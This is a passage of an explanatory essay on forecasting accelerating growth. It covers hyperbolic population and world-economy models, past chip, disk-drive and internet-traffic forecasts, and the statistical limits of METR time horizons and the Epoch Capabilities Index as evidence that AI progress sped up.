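Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. Their subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and they discussed ways to limit family size to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek for this reason. But the condition failed decades before population reached any physical limit. As Cohen pointed out, people chose to have fewer children,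 which the equation did not allow for.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700 and departed from it in the twenty-first century. The paper forecasts a population peak in 2030 instead of the infinite population that a hyperbola implies. Like the hyperbolic forecasts, this one relies on the shape of a fitted curve. The United Nations' 2024 projection, which models births and deaths directly, puts the peak much later, in the 2080s.

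### Explosive growth in the world economy

The same kind of equation can describe the world's total economic output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one to estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE. Without random shocks, the core of the model is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B),

where Y is gross world product and s is a constant. The growth rate is sY^B, so B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and any positive value makes growth hyperbolic. Roodman's preferred estimate was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles.

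Earlier researchers mostly fitted the solution of this equation to the data and treated every deviation as an unexplained error. Roodman instead added a term for outside influences, such as depreciation, and included random shocks at every moment. The shocks accumulate, so an early epidemic or change in climate can delay later growth by centuries. In this model, the actual history is one of many possible histories, and output at each date has a probability distribution. In principle, this also makes infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty.

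The shocks made almost no difference to that conclusion. Starting from the world economy of 2019, the model gave a probability of about 10^(−69) that output never becomes infinite, and the median year for it to do so was 2047. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043, whereas standard forecasts are about 3% or less.

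The model fits the long record closely, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. If the model described the randomness correctly, only about a fifth of observations would fall in that range. One likely reason is that estimates of ancient output are partly guesswork and probably much smoother than the real history. The close fit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The model also fits data from recent decades less well, and those data matter most for a forecast.

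By a rough calculation that leaves out outside influences and shocks, an economy growing at rate g reaches infinity after 1/(Bg) years. Growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year for that to happen in 2047. Roodman notes that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of only about 3.6% a year. At that rate the formula gives 50 years, which moves the date to about 2069.

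Roodman acknowledges that his model does not match the stable growth of recent decades and suggests that a model with several variables might do better. Population is an obvious candidate for a separate variable. For most of history, a richer world could support more people, who produced more ideas and more output. That link no longer holds, because family size has fallen as countries have become richer. In the United States, which has long been near the economic frontier, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

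Roodman does not take the infinity literally but argues that economists should not dismiss the acceleration. Standard theory explains it easily. Everyone can use a new idea at once, so doubling people, capital and ideas more than doubles output. The theory explains steady growth less easily, since the usual models produce it only when economists assume it. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find, but Roodman shows that growth can still accelerate if the other inputs increase fast enough. On this view, the steady growth of the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from the hyperbola, and artificial intelligence is the most plausible cause of a return to it. Roodman also accepts that growth could instead use up natural resources and cause output to collapse.

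In a 2000 paper that Roodman discusses, the economist Robin Hanson offered a rival description of the same history, without smooth acceleration. He modelled world output as a sum of exponentials, each with its own growth rate. Faster ones start small and eventually dominate, so the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as changes from one steady rate to another. Hanson expected another such change and suggested that output would then double in a matter of days. This forecast is at least as dramatic as Roodman's, but it allows for long periods of steady growth before the next change, so recent data are weaker evidence against it.

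The case against the smooth hyperbola gets stronger with each year that growth fails to rise. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047 requires the world economy to be growing by nearly 9% a year by 2026, but it has grown by only about 3% a year since 2019. If growth stays constant, the formula always gives the same number of years to infinity, so the forecast date becomes one year later every year.

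## What happened to forecasts made while chips, disks and networks were speeding up?

The growth rates of world population and output change over centuries, so few forecasters see them rise and fall within a career. Progress in computer chips, disk drives and the internet sped up within a few years in the 1990s, and people in those industries published forecasts while it was happening. Those forecasts show how quickly people recognised the acceleration and whether it lasted long enough to be worth extrapolating. In an earlier case, Gordon Moore correctly predicted a slowdown in chip progress.

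### Moore's forecast of a slowdown

Moore's 1965 forecast extended a steady trend from only five data points, EEJournal notes. The number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected this rate to continue in the short term, "if not to increase", and to stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. The industry met that projection through advances in manufacturing and design, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

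By 1975, Moore expected the rate to fall. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he divided the growth since 1959 into three parts to work out how long yearly doubling could last.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

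Moore saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines, because the defects that spoil larger chips were not fundamental and line widths were still far from any physical limit. But he thought clever design could contribute at most another factor of four. Designers had already gained a factor of 100 by removing wasted space between components, and the newest memory chips had little left to remove.

The other two sources had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, and that chips would have several million components within ten years, compared with about 67 million if doubling had stayed yearly. Our World in Data finds that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century.

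The two-year figure was mainly a forecast, since Moore's paper opens by saying that complexity had doubled about every year since the first integrated circuits. People often describe the figure instead as a correction to match experience, and the Computer History Museum says that Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. A curve fitted to overall complexity would have been a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no sign of the coming slowdown. Moore could predict the change because he knew what had produced the growth and which part of it was running out.

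### Chip prices in the 1990s

Chipmakers measure their pace by the technology cycle, the time they take to shrink the width of a chip's smallest feature by 30%, which roughly halves the area of each component. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, report that Intel's cycle averaged 2.9 years until 1994 and 1.9 years over the following two decades.

Prices changed more abruptly. After adjustment for quality, microprocessor prices fell by about 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 and 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. Statistical tests that did not assume in advance when the rate changed found significant breaks in 1994 and 2001, so the acceleration and the slowdown that followed are unlikely to be due to chance.

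The acceleration in chip technology had lasted about seven years before many economists knew about it. Dale Jorgenson first brought it to their attention in 2001, according to Byrne and colleagues, and chip prices began to fall more slowly that same year. Anyone who then extended the 63% annual rate of decline would have expected prices to fall 20-fold by 2004, but they fell less than fivefold. The old 30% rate implied a threefold fall, which was too pessimistic by a factor of 1.6, while the newer rate was too optimistic by a factor of 4.3.

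Prices also sped up more than the technology did. With the shorter cycle, component area shrank by about 31% a year instead of 22%, about one and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale, but microprocessor prices began to fall almost three times as fast. Part of the difference came from improvements that a transistor count misses, such as memory built into the processor. Profit margins also affected prices, especially for memory chips, whose market alternated between shortage and glut.

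When margins recovered after 2001, prices fell more slowly even though the technology cycle had not lengthened. Intel's production cost per transistor on its leading chips fell by a fairly steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. A forecaster who looked only at prices would have seen a large acceleration and then a large slowdown, although the underlying technology sped up less and did not slow down. The timing of the acceleration was also unclear. The industry's official roadmap first dated the shorter cycle to the mid-1990s, but its 2005 edition moved the change to 1998, several years after prices had begun to fall faster.

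Official statistics later showed a much sharper slowdown, most of which came from faulty measurement. The US producer price index for microprocessors fell by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, while Byrne and colleagues estimated that prices adjusted for performance fell by 42% a year. Over four years, a price falls by about a fifth at the first rate and by almost nine-tenths at the second.

The official index followed the price of each chip model over time. This had worked while Intel cut the prices of old models whenever better ones came out. Every model Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of those it introduced after 2009 did. If an old chip stays at $300 and Intel releases one twice as fast for $300, buyers get more for their money, but the index records no change. Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how price varied with performance among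 newly introduced chips.

Their estimate still shows some slowdown. Performance on standard tests rose by 60% a year from 1990 to 2000, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. The 42% figure is much higher than the 19% a year that Coyle and Hampton found for the cost of computing on ordinary processors between 2005 and 2015. The periods and methods differ, but a gap this large means economists still disagree, years later, about how much chip progress slowed.

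Faster progress in chips contributed to faster growth in the whole US economy. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004. An ordinary boom can also produce a few good years, so economists raised their long-run forecasts only gradually, mostly towards the end of the 1990s. US government forecasters came to assume that much of the increase in growth would last. After 2004, growth in output per hour fell back to roughly its earlier rate, well below their projections.

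### Disk drives

Progress in disk drives accelerated more clearly and for longer. The usual measure is areal density, the number of bits per square inch of disk. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, show that it grew by about 25% a year until around 1990, then by 60% and finally by 100%, with both increases coming in little more than a decade.

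People in the field noticed the first rise in the growth rate of disk density within a few years but disagreed on its size. Physics Today (1995) reported in April that density had grown by 27% a year over the past decade and that a rate of at least 40% had emerged since about 1990. Two months later, APS News' *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage* (1995) put recent growth at about 60% a year. In it, Mark Kryder, a magnetic storage specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that density could reach 10 gigabits per square inch by 2001 at that rate. Disks reached this density in about 2000. Extending the new rate worked well over those five or six years, though assuming some further acceleration would have worked slightly better.

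The same approach failed after the second rise. In 2002 the science writer Brian Hayes replaced a 3-gigabyte drive from 1997 with a 120-gigabyte one, and he pointed out in an article that the trend implied a 120-terabyte (120,000-gigabyte) drive by about 2012. His follow-up, *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* (Hayes, 2016), reported that the largest drives just reaching the market held 10 terabytes, when the old trend would have put them at more than 1,000. Hayes had assumed only that the latest rate would hold, with no further acceleration, and the projection was still more than a hundred times too high after 14 years.

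Hayes thought the rapid growth needed more explanation than the slowdown. More sensitive read heads let drives detect smaller magnetic regions, and manufacturers then packed those regions more tightly by magnetising them at right angles to the disk. No comparable innovation followed. Density rose from roughly 40 gigabits per square inch in 2003 to about 1,100 in 2016. That is about 30% growth a year, close to the rate before 1990.

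Kryder and Kim's forecast in *After Hard Drives* (2009) looked much more cautious. To judge whether any new kind of memory could compete with hard disks in 2020, they assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gave the capacity as more than 14 terabytes, without explaining the difference.

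Their forecast of 40% annual growth was far below the rate of the boom and close to the 50-year average, about 38% on Hayes's figures, but it was still too high. The Register (2014) checked the forecast halfway through and found that 2.5-inch drives held 500 to 600 gigabytes per disk. Capacity would have had to grow by more than 80% a year from then on to reach 40 terabytes by 2020. A two-disk 2.5-inch drive held about 2 terabytes in 2020, a twentieth of the paper's forecast and a seventh of the news report's.

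The price forecast of $40 for 40 terabytes, or $1 a terabyte, also failed. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* gives the average price the cloud storage company paid for drives, mostly larger models bought in bulk. That price fell from $114 a terabyte in 2009 to $14 in November 2022, an average of about 15% a year. Even a large buyer was paying 14 times the forecast price almost two years after the target date.

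*patting myself on back* (dshr, 2017), a post on a data storage blog, shows that disk prices began falling more slowly in 2010. Floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make disk drives, but not until October 2011, so they don't excuse the forecast. By 2014, disk storage cost more than seven times what it would have if the earlier trend had continued.

The main conclusion of Kryder and Kim's study held up better than its assumption of a steady trend in hard disks, which was too optimistic. They expected hard disks to remain considerably cheaper per terabyte than any rival, and in 2016 Hayes still put drives made from flash memory chips at 5 to 10 times the price of hard disks. They also expected flash to reach technical limits before 2020 that would stop it from replacing hard disks, but by 2016 it had overtaken them in density and replaced them in about a quarter of new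 laptops.

Density then almost stopped growing. Tom's Hardware reports that the capacity of the largest drives doubled from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021, while density stayed near 1.1 terabits per square inch for several years. So most of the extra capacity must have come from fitting more disk surface into each drive. Someone who tracked capacity would have seen steady progress, but a case can hold only a limited number of disks.

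Hayes's experience led him to base a second forecast on the 50-year trend, under which density grows tenfold every seven years. From 10 terabytes in 2016, this implies about 250 terabytes in 2026 and a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) in about 2031, though Hayes put "big error bars" around the 2031 date. Seagate now makes drives with more than 4 terabytes on each disk, so a drive with ten disks would hold a little over 40. Even the forecast based on the long-run trend therefore looks about six times too high for 2026.

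Recently, however, hard disks and flash drives have both doubled in price because AI data centres need so much storage, Shanklin (2026) reports in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. Because the increase reflects demand, it is weak evidence about whether the technology itself has slowed.

### Internet traffic

Internet traffic growth accelerated more than progress in chips or disks did, but for a much shorter time. The US National Science Foundation paid for the main network, or backbone, until the end of 1994 and published good statistics on it. Traffic doubled about once a year in the early 1990s, then grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 combined, or one doubling every 110 days or so. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that growth had returned to about 100% a year by 1997.

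Many people in the industry went on quoting the faster rate. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* gives several examples. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. The head of Level 3, which built fibre-optic networks, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not keep up. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to each other, quoted a doubling time of about a hundred days, but the exchange's own statistics showed a doubling time of more than 200 days over the previous year.

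The next table projects traffic at the two rates, starting from an estimated 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996, and compares the results with Odlyzko's estimates in *Bytes and bits* (2002). All values are in terabytes a month for December of each year.

| Year | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Estimated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 240,000 | 6,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
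| 1999 | 3 million | 12,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 37 million | 24,000 | 20,000–35,000 |

The fast forecast was at least four times too high after one year and more than a thousand times too high after four. A forecast of yearly doubling stayed within the estimated range throughout. But extending the old trend from December 1994, without the jump that followed, would have given only about 1,000 terabytes a month for 2000, at least 20 times too low. The best forecast applied the old growth rate to the traffic level after the jump.

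Better data would have helped people see this. Once private companies ran the backbone, most of them kept their traffic figures to themselves, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to rely partly on indirect evidence. Their "doubling each year" covers growth of 70% to 150%, and one consulting firm estimated 200%. All of these estimates are far below the roughly 1,000% annual growth that doubling every 100 days would require.

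Simple arithmetic could also have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

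Some people defended the claim by applying it to network capacity instead of traffic. Capacity did grow faster than traffic on some routes. On the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, capacity grew by 165% a year between 1996 and 2001, while traffic grew by 88%. Even 165% is far below the claimed rate, and the gap between capacity and traffic growth meant that networks were becoming emptier. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of this link in late 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its usual trend.

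Investors acted on the faster figure. If demand for fibre was growing faster than supply, companies that built networks could expect almost unlimited sales. Odlyzko thought the claim had surely helped inflate the bubble in optical networking shares, and perhaps the wider bubble in technology shares. In a message reproduced in *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (Lee, 2010), Odlyzko associated the "100 days" version with the internet provider UUNet and its owner, WorldCom. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, though accounting fraud was a major cause.

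### Predictions that progress would end

People have also been too quick to predict the end of exponential progress. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) describes speculation about the end of Moore's law as almost as old as the law itself. Moore himself said in 2005 that he had several times thought the industry had reached the end. By his own measure, the number of components on a chip, any prediction that the doubling would stop before the 2020s was too early.

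However, many who announced the end of Moore's law were thinking of other measures, some of which did slow. The next table combines figures from Byrne and colleagues, Our World in Data and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *How Semiconductors Save Consumers Money* (2016).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of desktop processors | Rising until about 2004 | Almost no rise to 2013 |
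| Processor performance on standard tests | 60% a year, 1990–2000 | 29% a year, 2004–2013 |
| Intel's technology cycle | 1.9 years, 1994–2014 | About 2.5 years in 2015 |
| Price per transistor | Fell 36% a year, 1996–2015 | – |
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every 2 years | Still about every 2 years in 2023 |

Someone who predicted in 2000 that processors would soon stop improving would have been right about clock speed, partly right about performance and wrong about the number of transistors. The price figure comes from an industry group that wanted to show how much consumers had gained, and an average over 19 years can hide a slowdown near the end. Byrne and colleagues report that the area of a component shrank 400,000-fold between 1969 and 2014, which means density doubled about every 2.4 years. At Intel's 2015 pace of 2.5 years per cycle, density would still double about every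 2.4 years, so the slowdown Intel admitted to was mostly a return to the long-run average.

Predictions of limits for disk drives are easier to score because they came with numbers. *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, a 2000 IBM paper by Thompson and Best, lists three earlier predictions of the maximum density: 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch. The people who made the first two expected serious difficulties within five years and no further progress after ten. By 2000 the best drives stored about 10,000 megabits per square inch, well above all three limits.

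Thompson and Best knew this record and still predicted a slowdown. Each bit occupies a few hundred magnetic grains. If engineers halve every dimension, density rises fourfold, but the volume of each grain falls to an eighth, and so does the energy that keeps its magnetisation in place. Below a certain grain size, ordinary heat can reverse the magnetisation and erase the data. Thompson and Best calculated that existing designs would reach this limit at about 40 gigabits per square inch, and that changes to the materials and the shape of each bit could raise it to 100 to 200.

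They expected progress to continue and thought it might even speed up for the next few years, as it did. They predicted that growth would then slow substantially as density rose to between 10 and 100 times its 2000 level, or between 100 gigabits and 1 terabit per square inch. Growth did slow over that range, and density then stayed just above 1 terabit per square inch for several years. Grochowski and Halem agreed in 2003 that growth of 100% a year "must surely slow", although they noted that every past limit for magnetic recording had proved wrong.

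Thompson and Best were less accurate about how engineers would get past the limit. They thought that magnetising disks at right angles to the surface might raise the limit by a further factor of two to four, but noted that earlier enthusiasts had spent millions on the idea with little result. The industry adopted the technique within a few years.

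## Can benchmark scales support a claim of acceleration?

Nobody can measure AI capability directly, the way engineers can count the transistors on a chip. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both infer it from the tasks that each model gets right. The distance between two models therefore depends on the statistical method as well as on their results, so a claim that AI progress has accelerated depends partly on the choice of scale.

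### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

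Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β describe the AI. If t = h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β = 1 and about 1.2 hours when β = 0.6.

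METR fits each AI separately without using release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, but both are calculated from the same two fitted numbers. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) cautioned that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, so their agreement only weakly confirms any change in the trend.

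### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. It treats each benchmark as one question on which a model can earn partial credit:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that together best reproduce the known scores. Most models have results on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps let Epoch AI compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

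If α = 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The scale has no natural unit or zero, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with ln h in place of C and ln t in place of D. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, whereas Epoch AI estimates difficulty from AIs' scores. Epoch AI can therefore combine many benchmarks that have no human times, but an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines the two approaches by estimating difficulty from AI results and then calibrating it to human times, which lets researchers predict how long people would need for new tasks.

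### The same ranking can give different curves

Two scales can rank every model in the same order and still disagree about acceleration. Let x(t) be the frontier's level on one scale and y = g(x) its level on another, where g always increases. Then

y″ = g″(x)·(x′)² + g′(x)·x″.

If progress is steady on the first scale (x″ = 0), then on the second scale it accelerates wherever g curves upwards and slows wherever g curves downwards. Changing only the zero or the size of the unit makes g a straight line, so setting GPT-5 to 150 doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. Taking an exponential or a logarithm does affect it, because g is then curved.

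Benchmark scores alone cannot determine which scale is right. If we define Y = e^C and replace C with ln Y in the ECI formula, every predicted score stays the same, but linear growth in C becomes exponential growth in Y. The usual scale is simpler because it uses the same logistic shape for every benchmark, but that shape is an assumption.

Sceptics conclude that there is no good scale for plotting AI capability over time. A student who improves from 40% to 60% on an exam has not necessarily learned as much as one who improves from 60% to 80%. Likewise, equal gains in an AI benchmark score do not necessarily reflect equal gains in capability.

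Time horizons are measured in a real unit, the hour, but equal gains in hours may not be equal gains in capability. The time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case exponential growth in time horizons would reflect steady growth in capability. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined.

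### Judging a scale by its predictions

Forecasters can reply that a scale only has to predict well. If the logarithm of the time horizon has followed a straight line for years, extending the line may be useful whether or not each doubling is an equal step in capability. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. Epoch AI's comparison on unseen results is a stronger test, since a curve that fits past data well can still predict poorly.

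Testing an acceleration claim against benchmark results tests the choice of scale and the curve together. A claim that time horizons will accelerate on a logarithmic scale implies that a straight line fitted to past horizons will underestimate future ones, which later measurements can check. A forecaster can also predict the date when an AI will first complete half the tasks in a fixed set, which does not depend on the scale. These predictions make acceleration a testable forecast, but they do not establish that capability itself has accelerated.

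Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the scale's units. If one company takes two years to get from one level to another and a rival later covers the same range in one year, the rival was faster on any scale that ranks the levels in the same order. But the frontier passes each level only once, so this comparison can't show whether the frontier has sped up.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

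METR's curve assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line in ln t with a flexible curve, f, that all the AIs share:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − b·f(log₂ t).

P is the probability of success, a is the AI's ability, and b is a slope common to all the AIs. The curve f can rise or stay level but not fall. A second version also gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and let tasks from the same family be unusually hard or easy together. It also allowed for similar results on repeated attempts. An AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%.

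The fitted curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions beat a straight-line baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. These measures overlap, since they combine four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era.

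The flat stretch could have created a false appearance of acceleration, because frontier models crossed it at about the time in 2024 when progress in time horizons seemed to speed up. Crossing it means going from 2 to 30 minutes, which is 3.9 doublings, or 27 months at one doubling every 7 months. If the stretch were only a third as hard as its length suggests, steadily improving AIs would cross it in 9 months, and their time horizons would appear to double every 2.3 months.

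But the doubling time would return to 7 months once models had passed 30 minutes. Instead, the frontier doubled roughly every 3.5 months, rising from about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. This whole rise was above the flat stretch.

The flat stretch also had little effect on METR's published series, because METR assumes in its method that no such stretch exists. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the scores and horizons were almost identical (R² = 0.996). A speed-up in METR's series is therefore also a speed-up in the ability scores, and the flat stretch probably explains little of it.

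Another possible distortion would also affect the ability scores. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short software actions, and most of the rest require many steps. If an AI's success rate per step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate rises by 2 percentage points on a one-step task, but from 21% to 40% on a 30-step task. Long tasks may therefore separate AIs more sharply than short ones. A method that gives every task the same slope would then show faster progress once the best AIs reached the long tasks, even if AIs were improving steadily.

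The ECI might have a similar problem. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics and multi-step reasoning, at which the newest models are especially strong. The ECI formula lets discrimination differ between benchmarks, but it does not correct for a shift in what they test. This evidence is only suggestive and does not show how much of the 2024 speed-up would disappear after such a correction. Still, it means the ECI and the time horizon are not fully independent evidence of that speed-up.

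### Robust doubling times and fragile horizons

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although people differ widely in speed and some tasks have no successful human attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in its estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

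The doubling time is more robust because many errors move the whole trend line up or down together. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor, and the slope on a logarithmic scale does not change.

An error that grows with task length can change the slope of the trend. Suppose METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, so that a typical professional would have needed t^1.1 minutes for a task measured at t minutes. The true doubling time would then be about 9% shorter than the measured one, but a straight trend on a log scale would stay straight. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

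A claim of acceleration depends on changes in the doubling time, so a robust average doubling time over the whole record offers only limited reassurance. Errors that mainly affect the newest models are a bigger problem because they change the slope of the recent trend. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported several changes that mainly affect the newest models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% time horizons |
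|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep curves | Recent models up to 20% lower, earlier ones less affected |
| Using other reasonable success curves | Recent models up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks | Opus 4.6 40% lower, most others within 5–10% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models 10–15% lower, older ones less affected |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | Opus 4.6 roughly 25–40% lower, little effect before Opus 4.5 |

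METR considered the noise adjustment very uncertain, and most of the alternatives stayed within its published confidence intervals. But noise in the human times makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate was too high. This inflates the time horizons of the AIs that can do those tasks.

With the standard curve, the noise adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 0.65 doublings. If the newest of the 12 measurements in the earlier example were too high by that much, a quadratic forecast for a year later would be too high by a factor of about 2.7, and a straight-line forecast by a factor of 1.3.

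METR also found that more successes could lower an AI's estimated horizon. When it changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts that an AI this strong will succeed at almost every easy task, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

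With this much uncertainty, different trends can fit the data about equally well. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes together with an item-response model of the tasks. The four trends had nearly the same accuracy scores and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different.

### Running out of hard tasks

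METR can locate an AI's horizon only if METR's tasks include some the AI usually fails. Once an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the data rule out a low horizon but provide little evidence of how high it might be. METR's suite had 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the resulting 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at one doubling every 4 months. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, as quoted in Understanding AI.

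The problem predates Opus 4.6. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered most for the best models then, so one or two more successes would significantly raise a model's time horizon. Many of these tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, skills that AI companies were already targeting for commercial reasons. Measuring more models does not average out such errors, because every model attempts the same few tasks. Several new models in a row can therefore appear above the trend for the same reason.

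In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This was the last model in the original series. Saturation can make progress appear to accelerate, but it can just as easily hide an acceleration, since two models that can handle tasks far longer than any in the test may get almost the same score.

METR can add harder tasks, but it must then link the new measurements to the old ones. When it introduced an expanded suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier record (METR 2026). Some older models were no longer available, and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the test software. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that a change in the trend could go undetected. By early March, Cotra was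 describing the expanded suite as nearly saturated too.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

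Nguyen and Fithian warn that for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours that earlier tasks covered, difficulty may not keep rising in line with the logarithm of human time. If it rose half as fast beyond that point, steadily improving AIs would appear to double their time horizons twice as often, and if it rose twice as fast, they would appear to slow down.

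## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, and which curve predicted later results best?

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. METR's time horizons showed a smaller change, a 40% speed-up that Epoch AI dated to October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this more directly by comparing how well eight curves would have predicted later results.

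### The first estimate

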